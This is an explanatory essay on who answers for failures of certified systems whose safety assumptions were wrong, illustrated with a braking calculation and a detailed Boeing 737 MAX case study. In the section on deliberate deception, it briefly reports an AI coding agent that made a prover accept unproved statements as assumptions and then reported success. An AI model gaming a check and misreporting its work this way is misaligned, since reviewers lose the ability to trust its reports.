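# Who is accountable when a certified AI system fails because its model was wrong

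## How a correct proof can certify an unsafe system

A safety certificate is a formal statement, from a public authority or a private body, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Airliners and many medical devices need one before anyone may sell or use them, as do driverless cars in some countries. No one can test a product in every situation it will meet, so approval always rests partly on reasoning. Engineers write a simplified description of the product and its surroundings, then show by test, calculation or mathematical proof that the product behaves safely if the description is true. If the description is false, the system can hurt people even though the reasoning was correct and the system passed every check.

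Accountability is the duty to explain such a failure and bear its consequences, for instance by paying compensation, fixing the product or losing a licence. Deciding who has that duty requires defining some terms, because everyday words such as "model" and "error" have several meanings here.

### The safety model and the trained model

A safety argument rests on a *safety model*, a simplified description of the system, its users and its surroundings. The safety model consists largely of *assumptions*, which are statements that the engineers take as true without proving them. The *trained model* is the component of an AI system, such as a neural network, that learned its behaviour from data. In a driverless car, the trained model might be the network that detects pedestrians in camera images. The car's safety model would include a figure for how often that network misses a pedestrian, figures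 for the brakes, and a description of how pedestrians behave.

A trained model can make a mistake without making the safety model wrong. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating every machine-learned component as unreliable and designing the rest of the system so that its mistakes do not cause accidents. Suppose engineers assume that the network misses one pedestrian in a hundred and fit a radar to catch those. The safety model then allows for a missed pedestrian, but it is wrong if the network misses one in ten at dusk.

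Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a self-driving car uses machine learning to build and update a model of the road. Engineers can add a guard, a simple program that checks each planned manoeuvre against that model, and they can verify the guard to a very high standard. But the guard depends on the model, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, even a perfect guard will let the car drive on.

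### What an approval covers, and who takes part

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". For automated vehicles, engineers call that environment the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions for which the developer designed the system and the certifier approved it, such as dry motorways below a certain speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself because, as *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains, hazards lie in the surroundings, and a program has none until someone installs it in a particular aircraft. A certificate therefore covers a system only where actual conditions match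 the described operating environment.

The *applicant* is the company, usually the manufacturer, that seeks approval and normally writes the safety case. The *certifier* is the public authority or private body that approves the product or attests to its safety. In an *audit*, an independent *auditor* examines whether a company's claims match its evidence and its conduct, before approval or years after it. The *operator*, such as an airline or a robotaxi firm, runs the system, and the *user* is the person who flies it, rides in it or wears it. One organisation can have several of these roles, while passers-by bear some of the risk without having any of them.

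### Checking the product and checking the description

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the specification and the safety model fit the real world and the intended use. NASA's systems engineering guidance describes verification as proof that a product complies with each written requirement, and validation as evidence that it does its intended job in its intended environment. A product can comply with every requirement and still fail at its job because the requirements were wrong. The University of York's guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems lists defining and validating the model of the operating domain as a separate activity.

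According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) and testing, with very little mathematical proof. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to validation, because the safety requirements did not deal with every hazard. This claim presumably covers only accidents in which the aircraft's own systems played a part. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers also relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond.

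A *proof error* is a mistake in the reasoning or calculation that leads from the safety model to the conclusion. A *modelling error* is a mismatch between the safety model and the world, which makes a valid argument reach a false conclusion. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, removes most proof errors but does not remove modelling errors. The SRI International page *assurance cases* describes formal verification as showing that one formal model, typically of a program, is consistent with another, typically of its specification. Separate work must show that the first model matches the real program and that the second model captures what people wanted.

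Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI coding agents write security software and prove properties of it with an automatic prover. The prover accepted all 49,280 statements, but real defects remained. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. Nobody had stated the correct order as a property to prove, so no proof covered it. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with an independent implementation. Such a gap can be small. In one case in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of AI-written specifications, an AI system had to require that two numbers share no common factor, but it required only that they not both be even, which lets through 3 and 6.

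Proof still has value. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. More than 105 million test runs revealed no memory faults in the program's own code. The author found two bugs elsewhere, one in a part that nobody had verified and the other in the underlying Lean software, which is assumed to be correct in every Lean proof.

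Lean also had an error in proof checking itself in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a flaw in the core of the checker that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted as proved. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian reproduces in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

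### The braking example

A driverless car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its makers want to prove that it can stop within 30 metres. They assume that the brakes act at once and slow the car at 8 m/s², which is reasonable on a dry road. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels v²/2a before it stops, which in this case is 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. This is 5 metres less than the limit, so the proof is complete.

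Then it rains, and the car can brake at only 5 m/s² on the wet surface. It now needs 400 / 10 = 40 metres to stop, but the obstacle is only 30 metres away. At that point, v² − 2ad = 400 − (2 × 5 × 30) = 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Anyone who rechecks the proof after the crash will still find it valid, because the error was in its assumption about the brakes.

The formula also gives the margins for error in the proof's assumptions. Any deceleration above about 6.7 m/s² stops the car within 30 metres. At 8 m/s², the car stops with 5 metres to spare, so the brakes can act up to a quarter of a second late. On the wet road, the car would have had to travel below about 17 m/s to stop in time. A reviewer can compare these margins with tyre tests and weather records, which is much harder to do with only the conclusion that the car stops in time.

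Engineers have built real systems on this kind of reasoning. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that formalise a driver's legal duty of care. They aimed to prove that there would be no accidents if everyone on the road followed the rules. One rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front, based on both cars' speeds, the response time and how hard each car can brake.

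Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how much that distance changes with the assumed braking. In their example, two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the response time is half a second, and the car in front brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). If the car behind can brake at no less than 0.6 g, it needs a gap of about 40 metres. If it is on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. Keeping the longer gap in good conditions would be unacceptable, so assuming the worst everywhere doesn't solve the problem. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small segments, each with its own limits and its own proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly recognised which segment it is in.

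They also found a gap in the original equation, which compares only where the two cars stop. If the follower has better brakes, the equation can place it behind the leader even though it would have hit the leader before stopping. Analysis alone was enough to find this gap, but finding out whether a road is icy takes a measurement.

### What a small proved risk is worth

Engineers more often argue that harm is very rare than that it is impossible, and the chance of a false assumption then enters the sum. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a basic identity of probability theory. Applied to a safety case, and with the vertical bar read as "given that", it is:

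P(harm) = P(harm | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold) + P(harm | assumptions fail) × P(assumptions fail)

No probability is greater than 1. Putting 1 in place of P(assumptions hold) and of P(harm | assumptions fail) can therefore only raise the total, which gives a simple upper limit:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | assumptions hold) + P(assumptions fail)

Suppose the applicant has proved that the risk is at most one in a billion per trip if the assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail on one trip in ten thousand. The upper limit on the total risk is then 0.000000001 + 0.0001, or about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred thousand times the proved figure. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would leave this limit practically unchanged, because only better evidence about the assumptions can lower it.

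The true risk may be well below the limit, since most trips on wet roads do not involve an obstacle 30 metres ahead. If only one in a hundred trips where the assumptions fail leads to harm, the total risk is about one in a million. But the one-in-a-hundred figure needs its own evidence, and the original proof contains none.

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. This raises the overall chance to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They support their figure for flawed arguments with a study of retractions in biomedical journals, which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. That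 rate may not carry over to safety cases. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, which is their answer to the objection that doubt about an argument might lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

When an assumption fails only on some trips, as with the wet road, crashes are occasional and the operator has a chance to notice a pattern. An assumption can also be wrong from the start. Suppose there is one chance in ten thousand that the applicant has overestimated the brakes on every car it has sold. The upper limit on the risk of a single trip is the same, but if the applicant has made that mistake, the whole fleet has the fault at once.

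### Five kinds of modelling error

The simplest modelling error is a wrong number. For example, engineers might include braking in the model but assume a deceleration of 8 m/s² when worn tyres deliver only 6. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons braking can be weaker than expected, including overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and low tread.

An omitted factor is harder to spot because there is no number to question. For example, the formula in the braking proof has no term for a downhill slope. Ord and colleagues cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. No method guarantees a complete list of factors. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* recommends causal models of the system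 and its environment to narrow the gaps, but acknowledges that complexity will always leave some uncertainty.

Engineers can also make wrong assumptions about human behaviour. In the braking example, a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead of the car is in danger even on a dry road. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, explains that no one can ensure future safety on the road without assumptions about what other vehicles will do. In 2022, a working group of the engineering association IEEE published a standard that sets out the minimum assumptions developers must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. The group states that the standard does not guarantee overall safety.

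When someone uses a system outside its approved conditions, the safety model may still be accurate for the conditions it describes, but those are no longer the conditions the system is in. A model can also become wrong because the world changes after approval. Koopman and colleagues note that owners can fit stronger brakes and better tyres to their cars. If enough of them do, the cars in front will stop harder than the engineers assumed, and a following distance that was safe at approval will be too short.

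The wet-road crash could be any of several of these kinds, and which one it is affects who should explain it. If the applicant sought approval for all weathers but took its figure from dry-track tests, the applicant chose the wrong number. If the certificate covered only dry roads, the operator who sent the car out in the rain is the first to question, though one might still ask the applicant why the car could not detect rain and stop. If traffic has worn the road smooth since the approval, someone has to find out whose job it was to keep checking it.

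Deliberate deception is a separate matter. An applicant who knows that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and writes 8 has an accurate picture of the car but has misled the certifier. Ord and colleagues also leave fraud out of their analysis, and the law has separate rules for it, which depend on what people knew. In practice, deception can be hard to distinguish from error, for example when staff avoid a test because they fear the result. Philipp describes an odd borderline case in which the coding agent could not prove some statements, so it inserted commands that made the prover accept them as assumptions, and then reported success. A human reviewer caught it. Whether or not this counts as deception in a machine, the proof relied on assumptions that no person had agreed to.

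### Why fault is hard to locate in an assumption

The law has two main ways of assigning liability for an accident. *Negligence* makes a party liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. After the wet-road crash, a claimant in negligence would have to show that a careful manufacturer would have tested on wet roads, or that a careful certifier would have asked for the results. Under *strict liability*, a party is liable for harm without proof of carelessness, so the claimant would not have to show either.

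A faulty calculation is the easier case to investigate. Suppose an engineer wrote that 400 / 16 is 20. Anyone could have found the right answer at the time. The mistake is in one line, and the records will usually show who wrote that line and who signed it off. Calculation errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in the standard Java libraries that contained a bug for nine years. But once somebody suspects a calculation, they can redo it to find out whether it is wrong.

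Rereading the proof cannot show whether the 8 m/s² figure is right, because the engineers assumed it rather than deriving it there. The figure was wrong on one wet day, but that does not show that anyone was careless, since it was right on most days. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts might review the safety of physics experiments, treats miscalculation, faulty data and uncertain assumptions as separate ways for a risk estimate to fail. To judge an uncertain assumption, a court must ask what people could reasonably have known at the time. That knowledge is often spread across several parties. The applicant has the brake tests, the operator knows the local weather, and the certifier has seen what other manufacturers assumed.

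The applicant, the certifier and the operator also each accepted the figure, and each can defend doing so. The applicant used a figure that the certifier had accepted before. The certifier reviewed the evidence that the applicant chose to send. The operator relied on the certificate and may never have seen the figure. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that safety cases are often very large, and they expect evaluators to write a short summary for those who deploy the system. All three defenses can be true. Each party may have been a little careless, or may have reasonably trusted another to check the figure. Many legal systems let a court divide compensation among several parties, but to do so the court needs to know what each had undertaken to check.

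An auditor who checks only the arithmetic will always pass the braking proof. One practical remedy is an *assumption register*, a maintained list of a safety case's assumptions with the owner, evidence and limits of each. The entry for the brakes would give the deceleration that the proof needs (at least 6.7 m/s² from 20 m/s), the tests behind the figure, the surfaces and tyre wear that those tests covered, and the person responsible for keeping it up to date. Investigators could then start with a name and a set of test results, instead of having to work out from old emails and meeting minutes why everyone accepted 8 m/s².

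## Boeing 737 MAX: the assumption about pilots and who answered for it

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, followed fixed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning. It did what its specification required, so stricter checking of the software would not have caught the fault. The mistake was in the safety model, where Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and correct it at once. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

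### How the assumption set the safety requirements

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found in tests that they pushed the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

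Boeing needed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve the 737 MAX's design. Under the federal regulation 14 CFR 21.20, an applicant must show that its design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify that it has complied. The FAA must then make its own finding of compliance. The applicant does not separately certify the assumptions in its safety model. If an assumption comes from the FAA's own guidance, an applicant can certify compliance truthfully and still have a wrong safety model.

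The FAA told applicants in its flight test guide to assume that a pilot will take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, for instance by adjusting the stabilizer. Boeing told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, that it used this assumption and three others on all its models. The NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01), lists the other three. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise an unwanted command and could override it with normal control movements, that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, and that trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

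Boeing used these assumptions in a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers grade the severity of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how much backup the design needs. Certification standards usually allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. A single fault must never be enough to cause a catastrophic failure. Because it expected pilots to respond promptly, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. With that rating, Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

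The yardstick also implies a standard for the pilots. If unwanted activations may occur once in 100,000 hours but a crash only once in a billion hours, then at most one crew in 10,000 can fail to recover. Showing that by experiment, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Boeing rated the same malfunction as "hazardous" in a part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft can fly) that airliners rarely enter. Failures with this rating had to meet a stricter limit of one in 10 million. Boeing counted a one-in-a-thousand chance of the aircraft being in that part of the envelope towards the limit, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities objected to this calculation in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).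 The panel thought the FAA meant the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing which flight tests to run, not for calculating the chance of failure.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it in March 2016 to low speeds, where it needed to move the stabilizer further. Pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" rating. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the extension, and nobody adequately reviewed or validated the design assumptions again.

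### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in an engineering simulator, where it moved the stabilizer nose-down at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and corrected the movement. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a cause for the movement because it wanted to measure the pilots' response regardless of the cause.

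A likely cause of the malfunction in service was a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also set off other alarms. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, would start as the aircraft left the ground. The crew would then see messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. None of this appeared in the simulator tests or in the stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

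The table compares the tests with the three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS, using the flight data that the NTSB summarised.

| | Difference between the two sensors | Other alarms | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's simulator tests | Not simulated | None | Corrected the movement | "Major" rating kept |
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude warnings | Countered several commands, then switched off the electric trim | Landed safely |
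| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude warnings | Countered more than 20 commands over six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | The same, plus a master caution alert | Partly countered the first command, countered the second, then switched off the electric trim | 157 deaths |

All three crews responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed. If only one crew in 10,000 failed to recover, and the crews' results were independent, the chance of losing at least two aircraft out of three would be about one in 33 million. Three flights are too few to estimate the true failure rate, but they rule out the implied rate of one in 10,000.

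On the flight immediately before the accident, another Lion Air crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely. They switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light. The NTSB's account of that conversation does not mention the stabilizer. The next crew did not learn how hard the malfunction had been to diagnose.

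The Ethiopian crew had better information than the Lion Air crew. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had described the symptoms in an emergency directive and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, but the stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

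The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains why the procedure could fail. Once the electric trim is off, pilots must turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabilizer is out of position. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force. In a separate required test of handling with the stabilizer out of position, Boeing used 0.6 degrees, which is three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and its first command on each accident flight lasted nine or ten seconds, which comes to roughly 2.5 degrees, about four times as much as in the test.

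### What the inquiries found

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alarms at once. It addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA, because FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without giving clear direction on multiple alarms, and other manufacturers might have made them too. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also attributed the assumption to both Boeing and the FAA. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes him as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

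Boeing's defence that it followed official guidance is only partly convincing. The NTSB notes that the FAA let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly partly because manufacturers were expected to show that their controls and warnings minimised crew errors. The regulation also required an analysis of the warning cues the crew would receive. Boeing assumed correct responses without examining the warnings that would accompany the failure. The NTSB did not say that Boeing had broken a rule.

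The FAA had reason to doubt its own guidance. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that methods for validating assumed responses needed improvement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the standard three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968 and earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Boeing assumed four seconds for a runaway stabilizer, but an airline pilot on a routine flight, unlike a test pilot, does not know that a failure is coming. The FAA's guidance required applicants to formally justify a recognition time only if it was below one second.

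The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went furthest in assigning blame. In its final report of September 2020, the committee's majority described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The report also described a 2013 discussion within Boeing about not presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

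The ten-second response is relevant to whether Boeing was careless because it gave the company a specific reason to investigate further, even though one slow pilot does not show that most pilots would be slow. Boeing's own staff had seen the danger in a simulator, so a claimant in negligence would not need to argue from general principles that Boeing should have foreseen it.

A committee that the US Secretary of Transportation appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process took a more favourable view of it. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process and that it was effective. The committee noted that both had tested MCAS in flight, and that the rules did not require them to test combinations of mechanical and human failure. Boeing and FAA staff had concluded that a malfunctioning MCAS would look to pilots like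 a runaway stabilizer, for which they already had a checklist.

Critics had argued that the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft instead of amending an approval from 1967. The experts the Special Committee consulted said this would not have produced a safer aircraft, but the committee conceded that some industry assumptions were decades old and no longer valid.

The Special Committee's finding is limited evidence about whether the assumption was sound, because the committee was instructed to review the process and to exclude any technical evaluation of the aircraft or the assumptions behind it. Its conclusion that everyone followed the process is compatible with the NTSB's conclusion that the assumption was inadequate. The House committee argued instead that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed.

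The Special Committee also recommended something close to an assumption register. Manufacturers would give airlines a summary of the assumptions in each safety assessment, and airlines would check those assumptions against what happened in service.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a "qualified private person". Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which selected Boeing employees approve designs and make findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the Special Committee's report, Boeing had 1,399 of these employees, including 1,004 in engineering. An FAA office in the Seattle area supervised them.

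The inquiries disagree about how much this arrangement contributed. The Special Committee noted that the FAA had initially kept 58 of the project's 93 certification plans for itself and handed over approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, only after several years of review. It defended delegation as giving the FAA expertise that its own staff could not match. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that delegation is safe with adequate supervision but concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. FAA engineers could not have learned about the function's inputs, architecture or limits from the documents Boeing submitted. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who held delegated powers.

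These findings are consistent because the FAA could keep formal authority over the flight controls for years without learning the facts it needed to question the "major" rating. In that situation, what the applicant has to disclose matters more than who signs the approval. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not tell key FAA staff about its changes to MCAS before the FAA certified the aircraft and set the training requirements (Fortune, 2025).

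### What changed in the rules, and what did not

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119(b), as the FAA (2021) summarises it, prohibits the agency from approving a new or amended aircraft type unless the applicant has accounted for "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. This turned permissive guidance into a condition of approval. The Act also gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for pressuring them.

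Another provision requires applicants to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA took almost three years to publish an interim policy on it, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023). That notice was due to lapse after a year, and the FAA followed it with another of the same title.

In August 2024, the FAA (2024) issued a rule that standardised safety assessments for the systems of large airliners, including flight controls. It published the accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), three days later. Boeing had used the 1988 version of this guidance.

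Guidance on pilot reaction times took longer. The FAA aimed to revise it by the end of 2025, seven years after the Lion Air crash, according to Broderick in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the MAX recommendations on pilot response times in a 2023 report. Its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) provides a method for choosing test participants who resemble the pilots who will fly the aircraft. The method could make future simulator tests more informative, but it is not a federal requirement.

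Manufacturers still write their own safety assessments, and their employees still approve much of the work for the FAA. The Act does not specify a pilot reaction time, so an applicant and the FAA must still agree on what is realistic. In 2022, Congress exempted the MAX versions awaiting approval from a requirement for a modern alerting system, which helps crews decide which alarm to deal with first. In return, it required Boeing to improve the angle-of-attack system and give pilots a way to silence a false stall warning.

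### The criminal charge concerned deception

In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admits that its employees misled the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. This group decides how much extra training pilots need before they fly a new version of an aircraft. It therefore based its training decision on incomplete and inaccurate information, and airlines could train their pilots on a computer instead of in a full flight simulator.

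A different part of the FAA decides whether an aircraft is airworthy, and a different team at Boeing dealt with it. The hazard assessment was part of that process. The criminal charge was not for the "major" rating or the assumption that pilots would act immediately. If Boeing's technical pilots had told the training group everything they knew, there would have been no crime, but the hazard assessment would still have contained the same mistaken assumption.

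The deception and the assumption were still connected, because better training might have made the assumption more accurate. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, trial judge Reed O'Connor held in October 2022 that relatives of people who died were victims of the crime because the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. An appeals court later attributed the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. But the crew of the Ethiopian flight apparently used the cutoff switches that the FAA's directive prescribed, and the aircraft still crashed, so training would have needed to cover more than the existence of MCAS.

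The prosecution took five years and never came to trial:

- In January 2021, the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to its airline customers, $500 million to victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty.
- In May 2024, the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme against fraud. Its concerns included incomplete and false factory records, and they had nothing to do with MCAS.
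- In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting, as Fortune (2025) explains, that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the company's compliance monitor.
- In May 2025, the department and Boeing signed the non-prosecution agreement, and on 6 November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge.

The 2025 agreement was worth about $1.1 billion, according to news reports and court papers. Only $243.6 million of that was a new fine. Another $444.5 million went to a fund for the families, which comes to about $1.28 million each when divided equally among 346 estates. Boeing had to spend the other $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, counting from July 2024. It also promised not to contradict its admissions in public or in court.

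Some of the families asked the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit to undo the agreement and the dismissal. The court denied their petitions on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that the Justice Department had consulted the families as the law on crime victims' rights requires, and that their complaints about the 2021 agreement were moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone. It also held that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal was in the public interest. The court refused a rehearing in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Payments from the fund were due to begin in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

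### Boeing accepted liability in the civil cases

Boeing first responded to the families' lawsuits by arguing that FAA certification made it immune from liability. It made this argument in 2020, when about 100 suits over the Ethiopian crash were pending (Insurance Journal, 2020). The families asked Congress to block this defence, which resembles the federal preemption argument that makers of medical devices use.

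In November 2021, Boeing dropped the argument in the Ethiopian cases and accepted responsibility for compensating the families. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Nearly all the claims over both crashes have since ended in confidential settlements. A few families went to trial, where juries decided only how much Boeing should pay. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) lists verdicts of $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the crash, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court at the August trial.

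The civil courts therefore compensated families without deciding whether the assumption about pilots was negligent. The compensation confirms that a certificate did not protect Boeing in practice, but it leaves open how much testing the next manufacturer should do before relying on an assumption in official guidance. A claim by subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian might still produce evidence on what Boeing's managers knew. The subsidiaries say that Boeing overstated the MAX's safety when it sold them the aircraft, and they were still seeking testimony from a former executive in August 2026, as Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports.

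Others contributed to the accidents. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and the FAA revoked the shop's certificate. The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. These failings do little to excuse the flaws in the safety model, because a hazard assessment is meant to ensure that ordinary events such as sensor failures, repair mistakes and pilot confusion do not bring down an aircraft.

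### No individual answered for the hazard assessment

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, who had been chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His team gave information to the FAA's training group, and his job was separate from the engineering work on the hazard assessment. A grand jury indicted him for fraud in 2021, and the case that went to trial accused him of defrauding Boeing's airline customers by misleading the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to MCAS and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him in March 2022 (One Mile at a Time, *Boeing Avoids 737 MAX Crash Prosecution & "Felon" Label*).

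Boeing has admitted that its employees committed a conspiracy, but no employee has been convicted of it. Forkner's charges differed from the company's, so the two outcomes do not strictly contradict each other. The engineers who extended MCAS, the staff who rated the hazard and the pilots who briefed the FAA each knew some of the facts, but prosecutors in a fraud case must show what one person knew and intended.

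Boeing's leaders answered mainly to investors. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission claims that, after the crashes, they had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Neither admitted wrongdoing. Shareholders had also sued the directors for failing to monitor safety, and the directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle the case. No engineer or manager faced charges over the "major" rating or the simulator tests.

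### Why suing the FAA is difficult

Anyone who wants compensation from the FAA must use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence claims against the US government. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, a claimant generally has two years to file a claim with the agency, which has six months to respond. The claimant may then sue in federal court, where a judge decides the case without a jury. The main obstacle is the *discretionary-function exception*, which protects the government when its employees exercise judgment on matters of policy.

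The Supreme Court applied this exception to aircraft certification in *United States v. Varig Airlines* in 1984. A fire in a lavatory waste bin had led to the loss of a Varig Boeing 707 near Paris in 1973, killing more than 120 people. Relatives and the airline argued that the FAA's predecessor had negligently certified the 707, because the bin did not meet the fire rules. The agency had checked only a sample of the manufacturer's work and had probably never inspected the bin. The Court unanimously held that the government was immune. It reasoned that the manufacturer was responsible for complying with the rules, and that how thoroughly to check, given limited staff and money, was a policy choice that courts should not second-guess.

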